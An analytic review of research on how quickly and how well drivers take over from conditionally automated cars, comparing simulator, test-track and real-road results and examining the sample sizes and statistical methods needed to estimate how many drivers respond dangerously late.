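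The results suggest that a fast glance and a smooth manoeuvre depend on different things, so a test of one can't replace a test of the other. They are weaker evidence about causes, because drivers rated their own ability and the difficulty of the task after each takeover, and someone who had just braked hard may have rated the task as harder for that reason. Two other machine-learning methods gave a similar overall pattern, so the result is less likely to depend on the choice of model, but they used the same ratings.

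Drivers' satisfaction also did not reliably reflect the quality of their takeovers. People who checked their mirrors only briefly, liked taking risks and thought highly of their own skill tended to be more satisfied. A manufacturer that relied on questionnaires could therefore receive high ratings from drivers who had not looked properly.

Even when the model used all the information, its predictions of takeover time were off by an average of 0.88 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h covers 24 metres. An error that large would make it hard for a car to adjust its warning to its driver's predicted takeover time. A real car would also have to make the prediction before the takeover, without knowing how hard the driver would later say it had been.

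### Measuring time and outcome together

Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of how well a takeover went, but no generally accepted standard for choosing between them. Some indicators conflict. Some researchers regard a long minimum time to collision as a sign of a good takeover because the driver kept well away from the obstacle, while others object that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable. For a safety test, avoiding the obstacle matters more than comfort, unless the braking endangers someone behind.

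To find out whether an early response means the driver has regained control, researchers would have to record both the response and the outcome for every driver, including those who never respond. The following invented figures describe 100 drivers who each face the same hazard once, with the time budget the car would really provide.

| | Safe outcome | Unsafe outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Responded before the deadline | 81 | 9 |
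| Responded late or not at all | 2 | 8 |

Ninety drivers responded in time, and 83 drivers had safe outcomes. Of the 90 who responded in time, 9 had unsafe outcomes, and a faster warning would not necessarily help such drivers. If that number were 0 or 1, takeover time would be a good substitute for takeover quality in that situation, as supporters of the tests assume.

Before the test, the researchers would have to define an unsafe outcome, which could include a collision, an unintended lane departure, or a manoeuvre that forces another driver to brake hard. They would also have to keep recording until the driver had passed the hazard and was steering steadily again. The adjacent lane should sometimes be occupied, unlike in the BMW experiment, so that failing to look over the shoulder has consequences.

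One experiment in the Delft review comes close to this approach. Li and colleagues tested how much time drivers needed between taking over and reaching the limit of the system, judging the results against a collision rate they had set in advance. They tried four margins from three to six seconds, and four seconds was the shortest that met the target. A manufacturer could use such a result directly, because it links the time left after the driver takes over to collisions.

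Existing experiments could provide more of this evidence if researchers released their raw data. Zhang and colleagues ask them to publish the takeover time, minimum time to collision and peak accelerations for every event. If researchers also recorded collisions, reviewers could count how many prompt responses ended in one, which they can't work out from an average takeover time and an average crash rate.

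## Whether simulator results hold on real roads

Almost all the takeover times reported so far come from simulators. Only a few experiments have given people similar takeover requests in a simulator and in a real car to check whether the times, or at least the ranking of designs, hold on the road.

### Calm requests on a motorway

*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared 26 people in a fixed-base Jaguar simulator with 12 others in a Tesla Model S on two English motorways. Every 30 to 45 seconds, drivers got a request, spoken and shown as a picture, to take control or give it back, so each Tesla driver took over about 12 times in 20 minutes. The Tesla's Autopilot steered and held the speed, while an experimenter in the back seat triggered the requests. There was no danger ahead, and the researchers told everyone to respond only when they felt it was safe.

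| Time to take control | Simulator | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Range covered by the middle half of responses | 1.63 s | 1.16 s |
| Fastest | 1.97 s | 1.21 s |
| Slowest | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |

Drivers took over about 1.5 seconds sooner on the motorway than in the simulator, so a manufacturer that had relied on the simulator would have overestimated takeover times, which is the safer error. Some drivers also responded slowly on the motorway, so simulators alone don't explain the long tail of slow responses.

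But the two groups also differed in their controls and experience. The simulator drivers had to press a button on a touchscreen in the centre console, while the Tesla drivers could brake, steer or push a stalk beside the wheel. The Tesla drivers had also taken extra driver training, which the insurance required, and already knew systems such as adaptive cruise control. Eriksson and colleagues think the driving environment explains most of the gap, partly because people sense more risk on a real road. They point to older studies of in-car controls that found gaps of similar size. Their own experiment can't separate the effect of the road from that of the touchscreen.

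They also report a correlation of 0.97 between the two sets of times and call this strong evidence of relative validity. However, they sorted each set from fastest to slowest before calculating it, and sorting almost always produces a high correlation. For example, if four drivers take 2, 3, 4 and 9 seconds in a simulator and, in the same order, 8, 3, 2.5 and 2 seconds on the road, the slowest driver in the simulator is the fastest on the road. The correlation is −0.65 before sorting and 0.99 after.

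The 0.97 shows that both sets of times have a similar shape, with many quick responses and a few very slow ones, but not that the simulator ranks conditions correctly. The researchers also timed how long drivers took to hand control to the car, which allows one small check of ranking. In the simulator, drivers took longer to take control back than to give it up (4.56 against 4.20 seconds). On the motorway the order reversed (3.08 against 3.18 seconds), although a difference of a tenth of a second is too small to mean much.

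### A clear interface and a confusing one

A better test of ranking needs at least two designs. In *Usability Assessments in User Studies on Human-Machine Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, a thesis at the Technical University of Munich, Albers (2024) compared two interfaces in a fixed-base simulator and in a real car on a test track. The simulator reproduced the track. Each of the 52 people in the simulator and 61 on the track used only one interface.

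One interface followed published design guidelines, and the second deliberately broke eight of them. The second used smaller italic type, showed every message in white regardless of urgency, and had no warning sounds or steering-wheel lights. While the car drove itself, participants searched for shapes on a tablet, the same kind of task as in the BMW experiment. They received one takeover request 20 seconds before the car would brake hard by itself, and a later one with 6 seconds' notice.

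| Notice and interface | Mean in the simulator | Mean on the track | Track minus simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s, clear | 4.90 s | 3.49 s | −1.41 s |
| 6 s, confusing | 6.14 s | 9.07 s | +2.93 s |
| 20 s, clear | 14.53 s | 12.16 s | −2.37 s |
| 20 s, confusing | 15.76 s | 17.51 s | +1.75 s |

People responded faster to the clear interface in every comparison, so the simulator ranked the interfaces correctly. But they responded sooner on the track than in the simulator when the request was clear, and later when it was confusing. A silent message may be easier to miss in a real car, where daylight falls on the display and there is more to look at outside.

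In the simulator, people using the confusing interface took over an average of 0.14 seconds after the six-second limit. A designer who saw only that result might have expected a small improvement to fix the problem, but on the track the average was three seconds past the limit. The track average also understates the delay, because it excludes three of the 26 people who were in automated mode when the request came and never took over. The simulator understated the benefit of good design too. With six seconds' notice, the clear interface led people to take over 1.2 seconds sooner in the simulator and 5.6 seconds sooner on the track.

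Albers concludes that simulators are a valid tool for judging interfaces, and that problems found in a simulator will probably be worse on a track. This is useful for choosing a design, but it doesn't give a manufacturer a correction to apply to its simulator times. The error changes direction, and individual times varied so much that, by a rough calculation, the true gap between simulator and track for the clear interface with six seconds' notice could be anywhere between 0.3 and 2.6 seconds.

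Other measurements from the same experiment transferred unevenly. The share of time that people spent looking at the tablet was statistically equivalent in the simulator and on the track. What they did with their hands and feet was not so similar:

- With the clear interface and six seconds' notice, 73 percent of people on the track took over with a single press of the brake, against 35 percent in the simulator, where most used a button.
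- In partial automation, when they were supposed to hold the wheel, 17 of the 61 people on the track let go long enough to trigger a warning. Only two of the 52 in the simulator did so.

A simulator test would therefore have underestimated how often people broke the rule about holding the wheel.

People in this test were also in no danger if they responded late, and they probably knew it. The car travelled at 30 km/h with no traffic or obstacles, so it covered only 50 metres in six seconds and could have stopped in about 7 metres, braking at 5 m/s².

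### Repeating a track test in a simulator

Results from simulators and tracks sometimes conflict because researchers ran different tests. *Replicating Test Track Protocols in a Simulator*, by Brown, Marshall and colleagues, began with one such conflict in American research on collision warnings. In a simulator, drivers had responded faster when warned by either a sound combined with a display on the windscreen or a brief pulse of the brakes. On a track, other researchers had tried several warnings, including a beep, and found that only a tightening seat belt helped.

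The team repeated the track test in an advanced simulator at the University of Iowa, which has a complete car inside a moving dome. The 36 participants drove at about 35 mph behind another vehicle and looked away from the road to read out numbers. The vehicle ahead then changed lanes and revealed a stationary car. Participants were driving the car themselves, so the experiment tested warnings for distracted drivers rather than takeovers from automation.

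The simulator and track results were close when the timing was matched. The warning came 2.12 seconds before a collision in the simulator and 2.06 seconds before one on the track. On average, drivers looked back at the road with 1.16 seconds left in the simulator and 1.03 seconds on the track.

The simulator figure of 1.16 seconds comes from people who watched the video and noted when each driver looked up. The eye tracker in the same simulator gave 0.44 seconds. The 0.7-second difference between the two methods is more than five times the gap between simulator and track. Researchers who use different measurement methods in a simulator and on a road may therefore mistake a difference between the methods for a difference between the simulator and the road.

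Responses also varied less in the simulator than on the track, the opposite of the motorway experiment's result. If a simulator understates how much drivers differ, tests in it will miss some of those who respond slowly.

The close match has two limits. The researchers excluded 20 of the 56 people they enrolled, mostly because those people were too far from the vehicle ahead or weren't looking away when the event began. This made the events more alike but removed some natural variation in how people drive. Brown and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply to smaller simulators. Most of the takeover experiments described so far used simpler equipment.

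### Takeovers in Wizard-of-Oz cars

A Wizard-of-Oz vehicle lets researchers study Level 3 handovers in a real car without a working Level 3 system. *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which a driver in the back of a Volvo XC90 controlled the car with a second steering wheel. The 17 participants, all Volvo employees aged 29 to 63, followed a robot-controlled car around a test track at up to 70 km/h and played a game on a tablet whenever the "automation" was on.

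The takeover request consisted of a tone, a message and a tightening of the seat belt. Participants had to hold down two buttons on the wheel for 0.6 seconds to take over. Five to seven seconds after the request, the car in front moved aside and revealed a narrow path between traffic cones, like the entrance to road works.

Drivers took an average of 2.91 seconds to take back control after 4.5 minutes of automated driving and 3.53 seconds after 14 minutes. Much of the difference came from four people who released the buttons too early after the longer drive and had to try again. Without them, the average after 14 minutes was 3.12 seconds. The awkward buttons therefore seem to have slowed people more than the extra time away from driving did.

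All the participants got through the cones without a crash. Simulator studies had often found that people steer later after a period of automation than when they have been driving all along. On the track, participants steered slightly earlier after automation, with 3.2 to 3.4 seconds left before the first cone, compared with 3.0 seconds in manual driving. They also drove a little faster and cornered a little harder.

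Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that the more realistic setting may explain why automation did so little harm. But they also note that their drivers had practised with the cones and had several seconds to get ready before the cones came into view. In the simulator studies, the request and the obstacle appeared together, so the experiment can't show whether simulators exaggerate the problem or whether an earlier request solves it.

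The track times also provide a rough check on predictions based mostly on simulators. The average over both drives was 3.22 seconds. Pipkorn and colleagues calculate that the review by Zhang and colleagues predicts about 3.20 seconds for a ten-second time budget, while another published model predicts about 3.75. The first match is partly luck, because the track average would have been about 3.0 seconds without the four button mistakes. Still, both predictions were within a second of the track average, which is encouraging for average drivers in a mild situation.

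Some Wizard-of-Oz cars let researchers measure when people respond but not how well they drive afterwards. Bazilinskyy and colleagues seated eight professional driving assessors in the back of a Renault Espace, behind a wall with a screen that showed the road ahead. The assessors' steering wheel and pedals did nothing. They signalled a takeover by pressing two buttons, while the real driver in front kept driving. The sessions took place in Dutch traffic jams, and the assessors mostly watched the traffic, although they were allowed to look away.

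The participants may also have trusted that someone would step in. The assessors' written briefing called the car a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle, and the Volvo employees knew that a safety driver sat behind them. An owner alone in a Level 3 car has no such backup and could be more watchful or more hurried as a result.

### Why tests in real cars are mild

Researchers keep tests in real cars mild for safety. Pipkorn's team laid out the cones so that drivers had to steer precisely but never had to swerve hard. Peak sideways acceleration averaged about 1.5 m/s² after automation. In the BMW simulator, drivers with seven seconds' warning reached an average peak of 5.7 m/s² from braking and swerving combined.

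The best comparisons therefore measure a simulator's error in calm takeovers. Whether that error stays the same in an emergency depends on what causes it. The table shows two possible causes, with invented figures. In both cases, drivers in a calm takeover take 1.5 seconds longer to respond in the simulator than on a real road.

| Cause of the slower response in the simulator | Calm takeover: simulator / road | Emergency: simulator / road |
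|---|---|---|
| People hurry less because nothing can happen to them | 4.5 s / 3.0 s | 2.0 s / 2.0 s |
| People take longer to make out the scene on the screens | 4.5 s / 3.0 s | 3.5 s / 2.0 s |

If drivers were slower in the simulator only because they were unhurried, the gap disappears once they have to hurry. A manufacturer that subtracted 1.5 seconds from its simulator result for an emergency would then expect drivers to respond in 0.5 seconds, when they really need 2.0. If the picture on the screens slowed them down, the same subtraction gives the right answer. The manufacturer can't tell from calm tests which explanation is correct, so the only safe choice is to subtract nothing.

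### Takeovers in everyday traffic

Recordings of emergencies on ordinary roads could fill part of this gap, but the largest recent collection covers only Level 2 cars. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* describes 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models. In 65.6 percent of the takeovers where drivers braked or steered, they started before the assistance switched off. Many takeovers also began without a request, which leaves no signal from which to measure a takeover time, so the collection can't confirm or correct the times from simulators.

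In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 percent of these, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off, on average.

This doesn't mean that nearly four in five of these takeovers were dangerous. If the vehicle ahead holds its speed, the time to collision keeps falling until the driver brakes harder than

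*closing speed² / gap*

which is twice the braking needed to avoid a collision. A driver closing at 5 m/s with a gap of 20 metres can avoid the collision by braking at 0.63 m/s², but the time to collision starts to rise only above 1.25 m/s². The recordings nonetheless support a conclusion that researchers first drew from simulators, namely that a test has to continue after the driver's first input.

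Companies have also published response times from their own road trials. Eriksson and colleagues cite a Google report in which professional test drivers took 0.84 seconds on average to respond to failures of the company's prototypes, based on 272 events on public roads. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with averages from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Google's times come from alert professionals who were paid to watch for failures, so they are not a guide to how fast someone who has been watching a film would respond.

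### Missing records from Level 3 owners

The most direct evidence would come from owners of approved Level 3 cars, but neither their takeover times nor their crash rates appear to be public. The 2026 studies don't provide this evidence, since one recorded Level 2 drivers and the other tested assessors in a car that only seemed to drive itself. None of the existing datasets compared in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis* contains recordings of owners taking over from Level 3 automation. The closest is the open data from the European project L3Pilot, which contains processed indicators from trials rather than recordings of individual takeovers.

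Manufacturers may well have better data. According to Good Morning America, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot gives the driver ten seconds to take over, so the car has to time each response. If Mercedes-Benz published the share of drivers who responded within two, five and ten seconds, researchers could compare the full range of times, including the slowest, with those from simulators.

Even these records would leave gaps. S&P Global (2026) reports that Drive Pilot's top speed in Germany rose only to 95 km/h, so its records would not cover takeovers at 120 km/h. They would also probably contain mostly routine requests and few emergencies. The lack of public crash data is not evidence that takeovers are either safe or dangerous.

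### Which findings carry over

Several effects found in simulators have also appeared on real roads. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite road studies in which people took over faster after several rides, as they do in simulators. Other road studies they cite found that a takeover depends on where the driver is looking when the request comes and how much a non-driving task occupies their hands. The effect of occupied hands fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that holding a device slows takeovers.

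Attention also seems to return slowly both in simulators and on real roads. In one road study cited by Bazilinskyy and colleagues, drivers needed at least 15 seconds before they watched the road as much as in normal manual driving. The slower drivers in Kuehn and colleagues' simulator study took a similar time to check the mirror and speedometer. The two studies measured different things, but both suggest that drivers are not fully aware of the traffic for some time after they take control. Steering may recover sooner. Pipkorn and colleagues mention a study on public roads in which all drivers took over safely and were driving steadily again within five seconds.

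Takeover times measured in simulators don't reliably match those in real cars. For clear requests in calm situations, the two direct comparisons of takeovers suggest that simulator times are too long by roughly 1.5 to 2.5 seconds. For requests that are easy to miss, the Munich results suggest that simulator times are too short, which could make a system look safer than it is. A manufacturer can therefore treat its simulator times as cautious estimates only if it has checked in a real car that people notice the request. For emergencies at motorway speed, these comparisons don't show whether simulator times are too long or too short.

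### The comparison that would settle it

To measure how far off simulator takeover times are in an emergency, researchers would have to test the same people in the same event, both in a simulator and in a real car. The real-car test could use a closed track, a foam copy of a car as the obstacle, and a safety driver with a second set of controls. The seat, steering wheel, warning, instruments and method of switching off the automation would have to be identical in both.

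An emergency surprises people only the first time, so half the participants should start in the simulator and half on the track. Comparing the two groups' first emergencies would show how far simulator results differ from track results when drivers are surprised. Swapping the groups afterwards would show whether people who are slow in the simulator are also slow on the track.

Such an experiment would have to be larger than any of those above. If individual takeover times have a standard deviation of one second, researchers would need about 85 people in each group to measure the average error to within 0.3 seconds. They would also need to test at least two interfaces, because the Munich results reversed between a clear interface and a confusing one. With four groups, they would need about 340 people, three times as many as in Munich.

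If the error were the same for both interfaces, manufacturers could correct that simulator's times by a fixed amount, at least for similar emergencies. If it differed, as it did in Munich, they would have to check each new interface in a real car before relying on its simulator times.

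## The slowest drivers and the number of people a test needs

A takeover test involves a few dozen people, while a manufacturer may sell the car to tens of thousands. The few drivers who respond far later than the rest are among the most likely to crash, and a small test may include none of them, even if the simulator matches the road perfectly.

### Why the slowest responses matter most

Two warnings can have the same average response time but differ in how many drivers respond too late. In a hypothetical test of two warnings on 1,000 drivers each, the average response to both is 3.0 seconds. With the first warning, every driver responds within two to four seconds. With the second, 990 drivers respond after 2.9 seconds and ten after 12.9 seconds. If the deadline is five seconds, nobody misses it with the first warning and ten people miss it with the second. Martens and Zhang (2020) similarly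 write in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers may have taken much longer than the published averages, and that collisions come from the outliers.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, object that research on handovers has come to rely on means and medians alone. In their study of unhurried takeovers, which took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, drivers reading a newspaper responded more slowly than those monitoring the car, and their times varied more. According to the University of Southampton, the researchers advise designers to consider this whole range. In the later comparison with Tesla drivers, the slowest response in the simulator took more than five times as long as the median, so even in a small group, an average can be a poor guide to the slowest person.

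The average takeover time still tells us something about slow drivers. Across 397 test conditions, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean takeover time and its standard deviation. A design that shortens the mean will therefore usually narrow the spread too, which supports using means to compare designs. But the standard deviation was 28 percent of the mean in the experiment with the red stop sign and 47 percent in the one with the 60-second countdown, so a manufacturer can't calculate the standard deviation from the mean.

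Some conditions barely changed the typical response time but had a much larger effect on the slowest responses, according to research by Dinparastdjadid and colleagues cited in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020). Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may come from responses beyond the 99.999th percentile, such as those of a driver who is asleep. They say their review can't show how likely crashes are or what time budget would be safe.

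### What a run of successes proves

If a share *p* of all drivers would succeed in a test, the chance that *n* randomly chosen drivers all succeed is *p*ⁿ. With a success rate of 80 percent, for example, 20 out of 20 would succeed only about once in 87 tests, so a perfect result makes 80 percent implausible. By convention, statisticians reject any success rate that would produce such a result less than 5 percent of the time. The lowest rate that remains is the 95 percent lower bound:

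*lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)*

For 20 drivers this is 86.1 percent. A shortcut is to use 3/*n* as the approximate upper limit on the failure rate, which gives 15 percent for 20 drivers and matches the 85 percent success rate quoted earlier.

The table lists the number of drivers needed to show each success rate, calculated by rearranging the formula. The last column assumes 90 minutes per person and one simulator running 40 hours a week.

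| Success rate to show | Drivers needed if none fails | Drivers needed if one fails | Simulator time if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 20 | 32 | Less than a week |
| 90% (class C2) | 29 | 46 | About a week |
| 99% (class C1) | 299 | 473 | 11 weeks |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | About 4,740 | Over two years |

The 20-driver rule therefore requires nine people too few to show even the 90 percent for controllability class C2. Testing 29 people instead of 20 is easy, but few research groups could test 299. The experiments in the review by Zhang and colleagues had 35 participants on average. Many had about 20, and only a few had more than 100. Experiments in the most realistic simulators tended to be smaller.

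Researchers can collect more takeovers by testing each person several times, as 92 of the 129 experiments in the review did. But a person who copes well once is likely to cope well again, so nine takeovers by one driver are weaker evidence than one takeover by each of nine drivers. In the Delft experiment, none of the 466 analysed takeovers by 57 people ended in a crash. The lower bound for the share of takeovers without a crash would be 99.4 percent if every takeover were independent, but only 95 percent if each person always performed the same way. The right figure is between the two, and even that is too high for a driver facing a first emergency, because participants learn during the session.

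A poor design can also pass by luck. If only 90 percent of drivers can cope with it, all 20 drivers will still succeed in 12 percent of tests. A manufacturer that ran the test up to five times, with redesigns in between that made no difference, would have a 48 percent chance of at least one perfect result. To judge a perfect result, an assessor therefore needs to know how many tests came before it. A good design, one that 99 percent of drivers can handle, would fail the 20-driver test 18 percent of the time.

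### Ten drivers in each group

Small groups of drivers reveal little about crashes, as a recent experiment illustrates. Karimi, Barbin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles*, tested 30 Norwegian drivers aged 23 to 38 in a fixed-base simulator. Travelling at 110 km/h, the car requested a takeover five seconds before it would reach two crashed vehicles on a bend. Ten people could take control only with the pedals, ten only with a button and ten only by steering.

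| Way of taking control | Mean takeover time | Mean of the lowest time to collision | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedals | 1.04 s | 3.07 s | 0 of 10 |
| Steering wheel | 2.00 s | 1.81 s | 1 of 10 |
| Button | 2.49 s | 1.35 s | 3 of 10 |

The pedals look safest, and the difference in time to collision between pedals and button is too large to attribute to chance. The crashes are less conclusive, because even if pedals and button were equally safe, all three crashes would fall in the same group about one time in five. All ten drivers with the pedals avoided a crash, but that shows only that at least 74 percent of drivers would. The experiment is therefore good evidence for choosing pedals over a button, but it only weakly supports the claim that pedals are safe enough.

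The result also depends on what counts as success. Of the 30 drivers, 29 took control within five seconds but only 26 avoided a crash, so at least three took control in time and crashed anyway. A manufacturer that judged success by response time would have counted those three as successes.

### Estimating the share of very slow drivers

Engineers who can't test thousands of people can fit a curve to the times they have measured and use it to estimate how many drivers would miss the deadline. A common choice is the log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. If takeover times follow it, their logarithms follow a bell curve, and the log standard deviation measures that curve's width.

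Suppose the median takeover time is 3 seconds, the log standard deviation is 0.5, and the car starts to stop by itself after ten seconds. On the logarithmic scale, ten seconds is

*ln(10/3) / 0.5 = 2.41*

standard deviations above the median. About 0.8 percent of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so one driver in 125 would take longer than ten seconds.

However, the 0.5 is an estimate. If it comes from 30 participants, the 95 percent interval for the true value runs from 0.40 to 0.67. The table shows how the answer changes across this interval, assuming that the engineers know the median exactly.

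| Log standard deviation | Drivers slower than 10 s |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1 in 800 |
| 0.50 | 1 in 125 |
| 0.67 | 1 in 27 |

The highest estimate is 30 times the lowest, and a difference that large could determine whether a car is ready for sale. With 300 participants, the range would narrow to between 1 in 215 and 1 in 75. If the true share of drivers who take longer than ten seconds is 1 in 125, 79 percent of tests with 30 people will not include any of them, so the engineers would also have little warning that such drivers exist.

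These ranges assume a log-normal curve. If the engineers used an ordinary bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation, they would expect only one driver in 7,400 to exceed ten seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that a log-normal curve fits their collection of mean times better than a bell curve, but averages from different experiments need not have the same distribution as individual drivers' times.

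Even a log-normal curve can underestimate how long the slowest drivers take. In the comparison with Tesla drivers, the simulator times had a median of 4.56 seconds, and the middle half spanned 1.63 seconds. If a log-normal curve is matched to those figures, it predicts that a response will take 25.75 seconds or longer in fewer than one in a billion takeovers, yet a response that slow occurred in an experiment with 26 people. Most drivers may respond within a few seconds while a few do something else first, such as finish an article. Measuring the majority more precisely would not help predict what those few do.

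Karimi and colleagues fitted a Weibull curve, another common choice for times until an event. Their published coefficients imply that about 4 percent of drivers using the button would not have responded after five seconds in the emergency. For drivers using the pedals, the same formula gives less than one in a billion billion. That can't be true of car owners in general, because some of them will be asleep or ill, though it may describe alert volunteers who practised just before the drive.

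### Drivers who never respond

Average takeover times often leave out people who never respond, such as three of the 26 drivers (12 percent) on the Munich test track.

Survival analysis lets researchers keep such people in the data. Medical researchers developed it for patients who are still alive when a study ends, and it works for any event that some people haven't reached when observation stops. If a driver hasn't responded after seven seconds, when the car reaches the obstacle, researchers record the response time as "more than seven seconds" instead of deleting the case. Statisticians call this a censored observation. *Integrating survival analysis and machine learning for modeling overtaking duration* uses the same approach for overtaking manoeuvres that were unfinished when a drone's video ended.

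The result is a survival curve, which shows the share of drivers who have not yet taken over at each moment. Suppose 20 drivers receive a request with no hazard ahead, and the recording stops after eight seconds for ten of them and after 15 seconds for the other ten. Sixteen people respond within eight seconds, which leaves four, or 20 percent. Researchers can still observe two of those four. One responds after 11 seconds, and the other has not responded when the recording ends. The estimated share after 15 seconds is therefore half of 20 percent, or 10 percent. If the researchers had deleted the three people without a takeover time, all 17 remaining drivers would have responded within 11 seconds.

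This calculation, the Kaplan–Meier method, assumes that people who are no longer observed would have gone on to behave like those who remain. Stopping every recording at a time fixed in advance does not violate that assumption, but deleting a participant who was falling asleep does, because sleepiness also makes people slow to respond.

The assumption is harder to defend for recordings from everyday traffic. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* uses the method to estimate how long the conflict lasted in the 2,031 takeovers where the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead. The recordings show the end of the conflict in only 1,021 of them. In another 772, the system lost track of the vehicle ahead, either because it had left the lane, which may have ended the danger, or because the sensor data had a gap. The analysis treats both alike, and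 the paper acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong if losing track was related to how dangerous the situation was.

Simulator experiments also miss slow responses. In the experiment by Mole and colleagues, people supervised a simulated car that sometimes began to drift out of its lane without warning. Each trial lasted 15 seconds, and in 14.4 percent of them the driver had not taken over by the end. In some trials the car drifted so gently that the driver still had time to take over when the trial ended. Leaving these cases out of the average would make people seem quicker to notice gentle failures than they are.

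Takeover researchers already use survival models. Karimi and colleagues used them to compare the pedals, the button and the steering wheel, and *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) used one to find out which factors affect how soon drivers respond. The method needs nothing extra beyond a record of when and why researchers stopped observing each person. But it can't show how drivers behave after the longest time observed, or make up for missing data on people the researchers never invited.

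### Ways to need fewer people

Engineers can reply that they don't need to test every kind of takeover with 299 people. If they test the hardest situation, its failure rate applies to only a few requests. In the earlier example, 1,000 of 100,000 requests were hard. If all 20 drivers in a test succeed, as many as 14 percent of drivers could still fail in those situations. That would be 140 failures, or 0.14 percent of all requests.

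But drivers aren't necessarily slowest in the hardest situation. If drivers failed to respond to one in 200 of the other 99,000 requests, there would be 495 more failures, and a test with an urgent hazard and an alert participant would not reveal them. Failures in calm situations matter less if the car can stop safely, but they happen more often.

Another reply is that a manufacturer can pool the results of several tests. If it tests ten scenarios with 20 different people in each and all 200 succeed, the lower bound for the average success rate is 98.5 percent. The lower bound for any single scenario is still 86 percent.

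Pooling published studies has the same weakness on a larger scale. The 4,556 participants in the review by Zhang and colleagues faced different situations with different time budgets, and the researchers who tested them reported averages. If all of them had faced the same emergency and succeeded, they would have shown a success rate of at least 99.93 percent. Liang and colleagues also had to leave out studies that defined takeover time differently.

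The number of people a test needs falls much further if the car can stop by itself. Suppose a manufacturer accepts one dangerous outcome in 10,000 hard requests, and a driver's failure is dangerous only if the car also fails to stop safely.

| Stops that end safely | Driver failures the manufacturer can accept | Drivers needed if none fails |
|---|---|---|
| None (no fallback) | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
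| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 10 | 29 |

Engineers can repeat an automatic stop, known as a minimal risk manoeuvre, thousands of times on a track or in virtual traffic without recruiting anyone. It is therefore much easier to show that the car stops safely in 99.9 percent of cases than to show that drivers take over safely that often. This is a good reason to put more effort into the manoeuvre than into testing more people.

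The table, like the engineers' earlier example, is based on the assumptions that the car's failures are unrelated to the driver's and that drivers fail by not responding. In the experiment by Karimi and colleagues, most of the crashes happened after the driver had responded within the time budget, so a fallback that waits for a missed deadline would not have prevented them.

### Fitting the time budget to the driver

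In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, the Delft researchers propose giving each driver a different amount of time. They call the time left after a driver takes control the "takeover buffer". Drivers with a buffer of five to six seconds braked less hard and were more satisfied than those with shorter buffers, and they felt almost no risk. Results differed little between five and six seconds, so the researchers consider this range about right.

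They then asked how much time people would have preferred and turned the answers into a rule. The car predicts the driver's takeover time and adds 6.35 seconds if the prediction is three seconds or less, or 5.30 seconds if it is longer. The rule's average error in matching people's preferred time budgets was 13 percent smaller than that of a fixed seven-second budget.

However, everybody in the experiment had a budget of seven seconds, so a longer buffer only meant a faster response. A driver with a six-second buffer, for example, had responded after one second. The results show that people who responded quickly also drove more smoothly and felt more at ease. They don't show that a slow driver would do equally well with more time, because nobody had more than seven seconds.

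The improvement over seven seconds is also weak evidence for adapting the budget, because the researchers derived the rule from the same participants' preferences, and most of them wanted more than seven seconds anyway. A fixed budget of nine seconds might have matched their wishes just as well. Oddly, the rule can also give a slower driver less time. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 2.9 seconds would get 9.25 seconds, while one with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds would get 8.40.

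For the slowest drivers, the result depends on the predicted takeover time. The Delft researchers suggest using an existing prediction model, such as the one in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021). That model was trained on 519 of the mean times that Zhang and colleagues had collected, so it predicts how long a group takes on average. Its training data contain no individual times, such as that of a driver who took three times as long as the rest of the group. The Delft paper describes the 520 means as 520 takeovers, which hides how slow some individuals were.

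A car could adapt to its owner's habits over time, but people also differ from one day to the next. In the silent-failure experiment by Mole and colleagues, differences within the same person accounted for about 61 percent of the variation in how close people came to the lane edge before taking over, and differences between people accounted for 35 percent. The sample was small and everyone was supervising the car, so the figures may differ for Level 3. If they are similar, even a perfect estimate of the owner's average would leave most of the uncertainty.

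The Delft researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet driven with their adaptive budget, and they intend it for handovers that are not time-critical. In an emergency, the car can't give the driver more time than its sensors allow. Zhang and colleagues recommend increasing that time for everyone, through longer-range sensors or communication between vehicles.

### Data that would settle the question

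Much of the missing evidence may already exist in researchers' files. Zhang, de Winter and Varotto (2019) published the data behind their review in *Supplementary data for the article*, but these data describe studies and conditions rather than individual takeovers. Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to release data for every takeover. Those data should also include when observation stopped, whether the takeover was the person's first, and why researchers excluded anyone. Reviewers could then draw survival curves and check whether the slowest drivers fit the same curve as everyone else.

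To show that 99 percent of drivers can handle a particular emergency, researchers would need about 300 people who each face it once, without expecting it. Fifteen laboratories could each test 20 of them, as long as they used the same scenario, interface, time budget and definition of success, and agreed in advance on what to do with people who don't respond.

Manufacturers' records are the only realistic source of evidence for success rates of 99.9 percent and above. If 10,000 owners each received one takeover request a week, the cars would record 520,000 responses in a year, and the manufacturer could count the very slow ones instead of estimating their number from a curve. As in Mercedes-Benz's records, few of the requests would involve emergencies.

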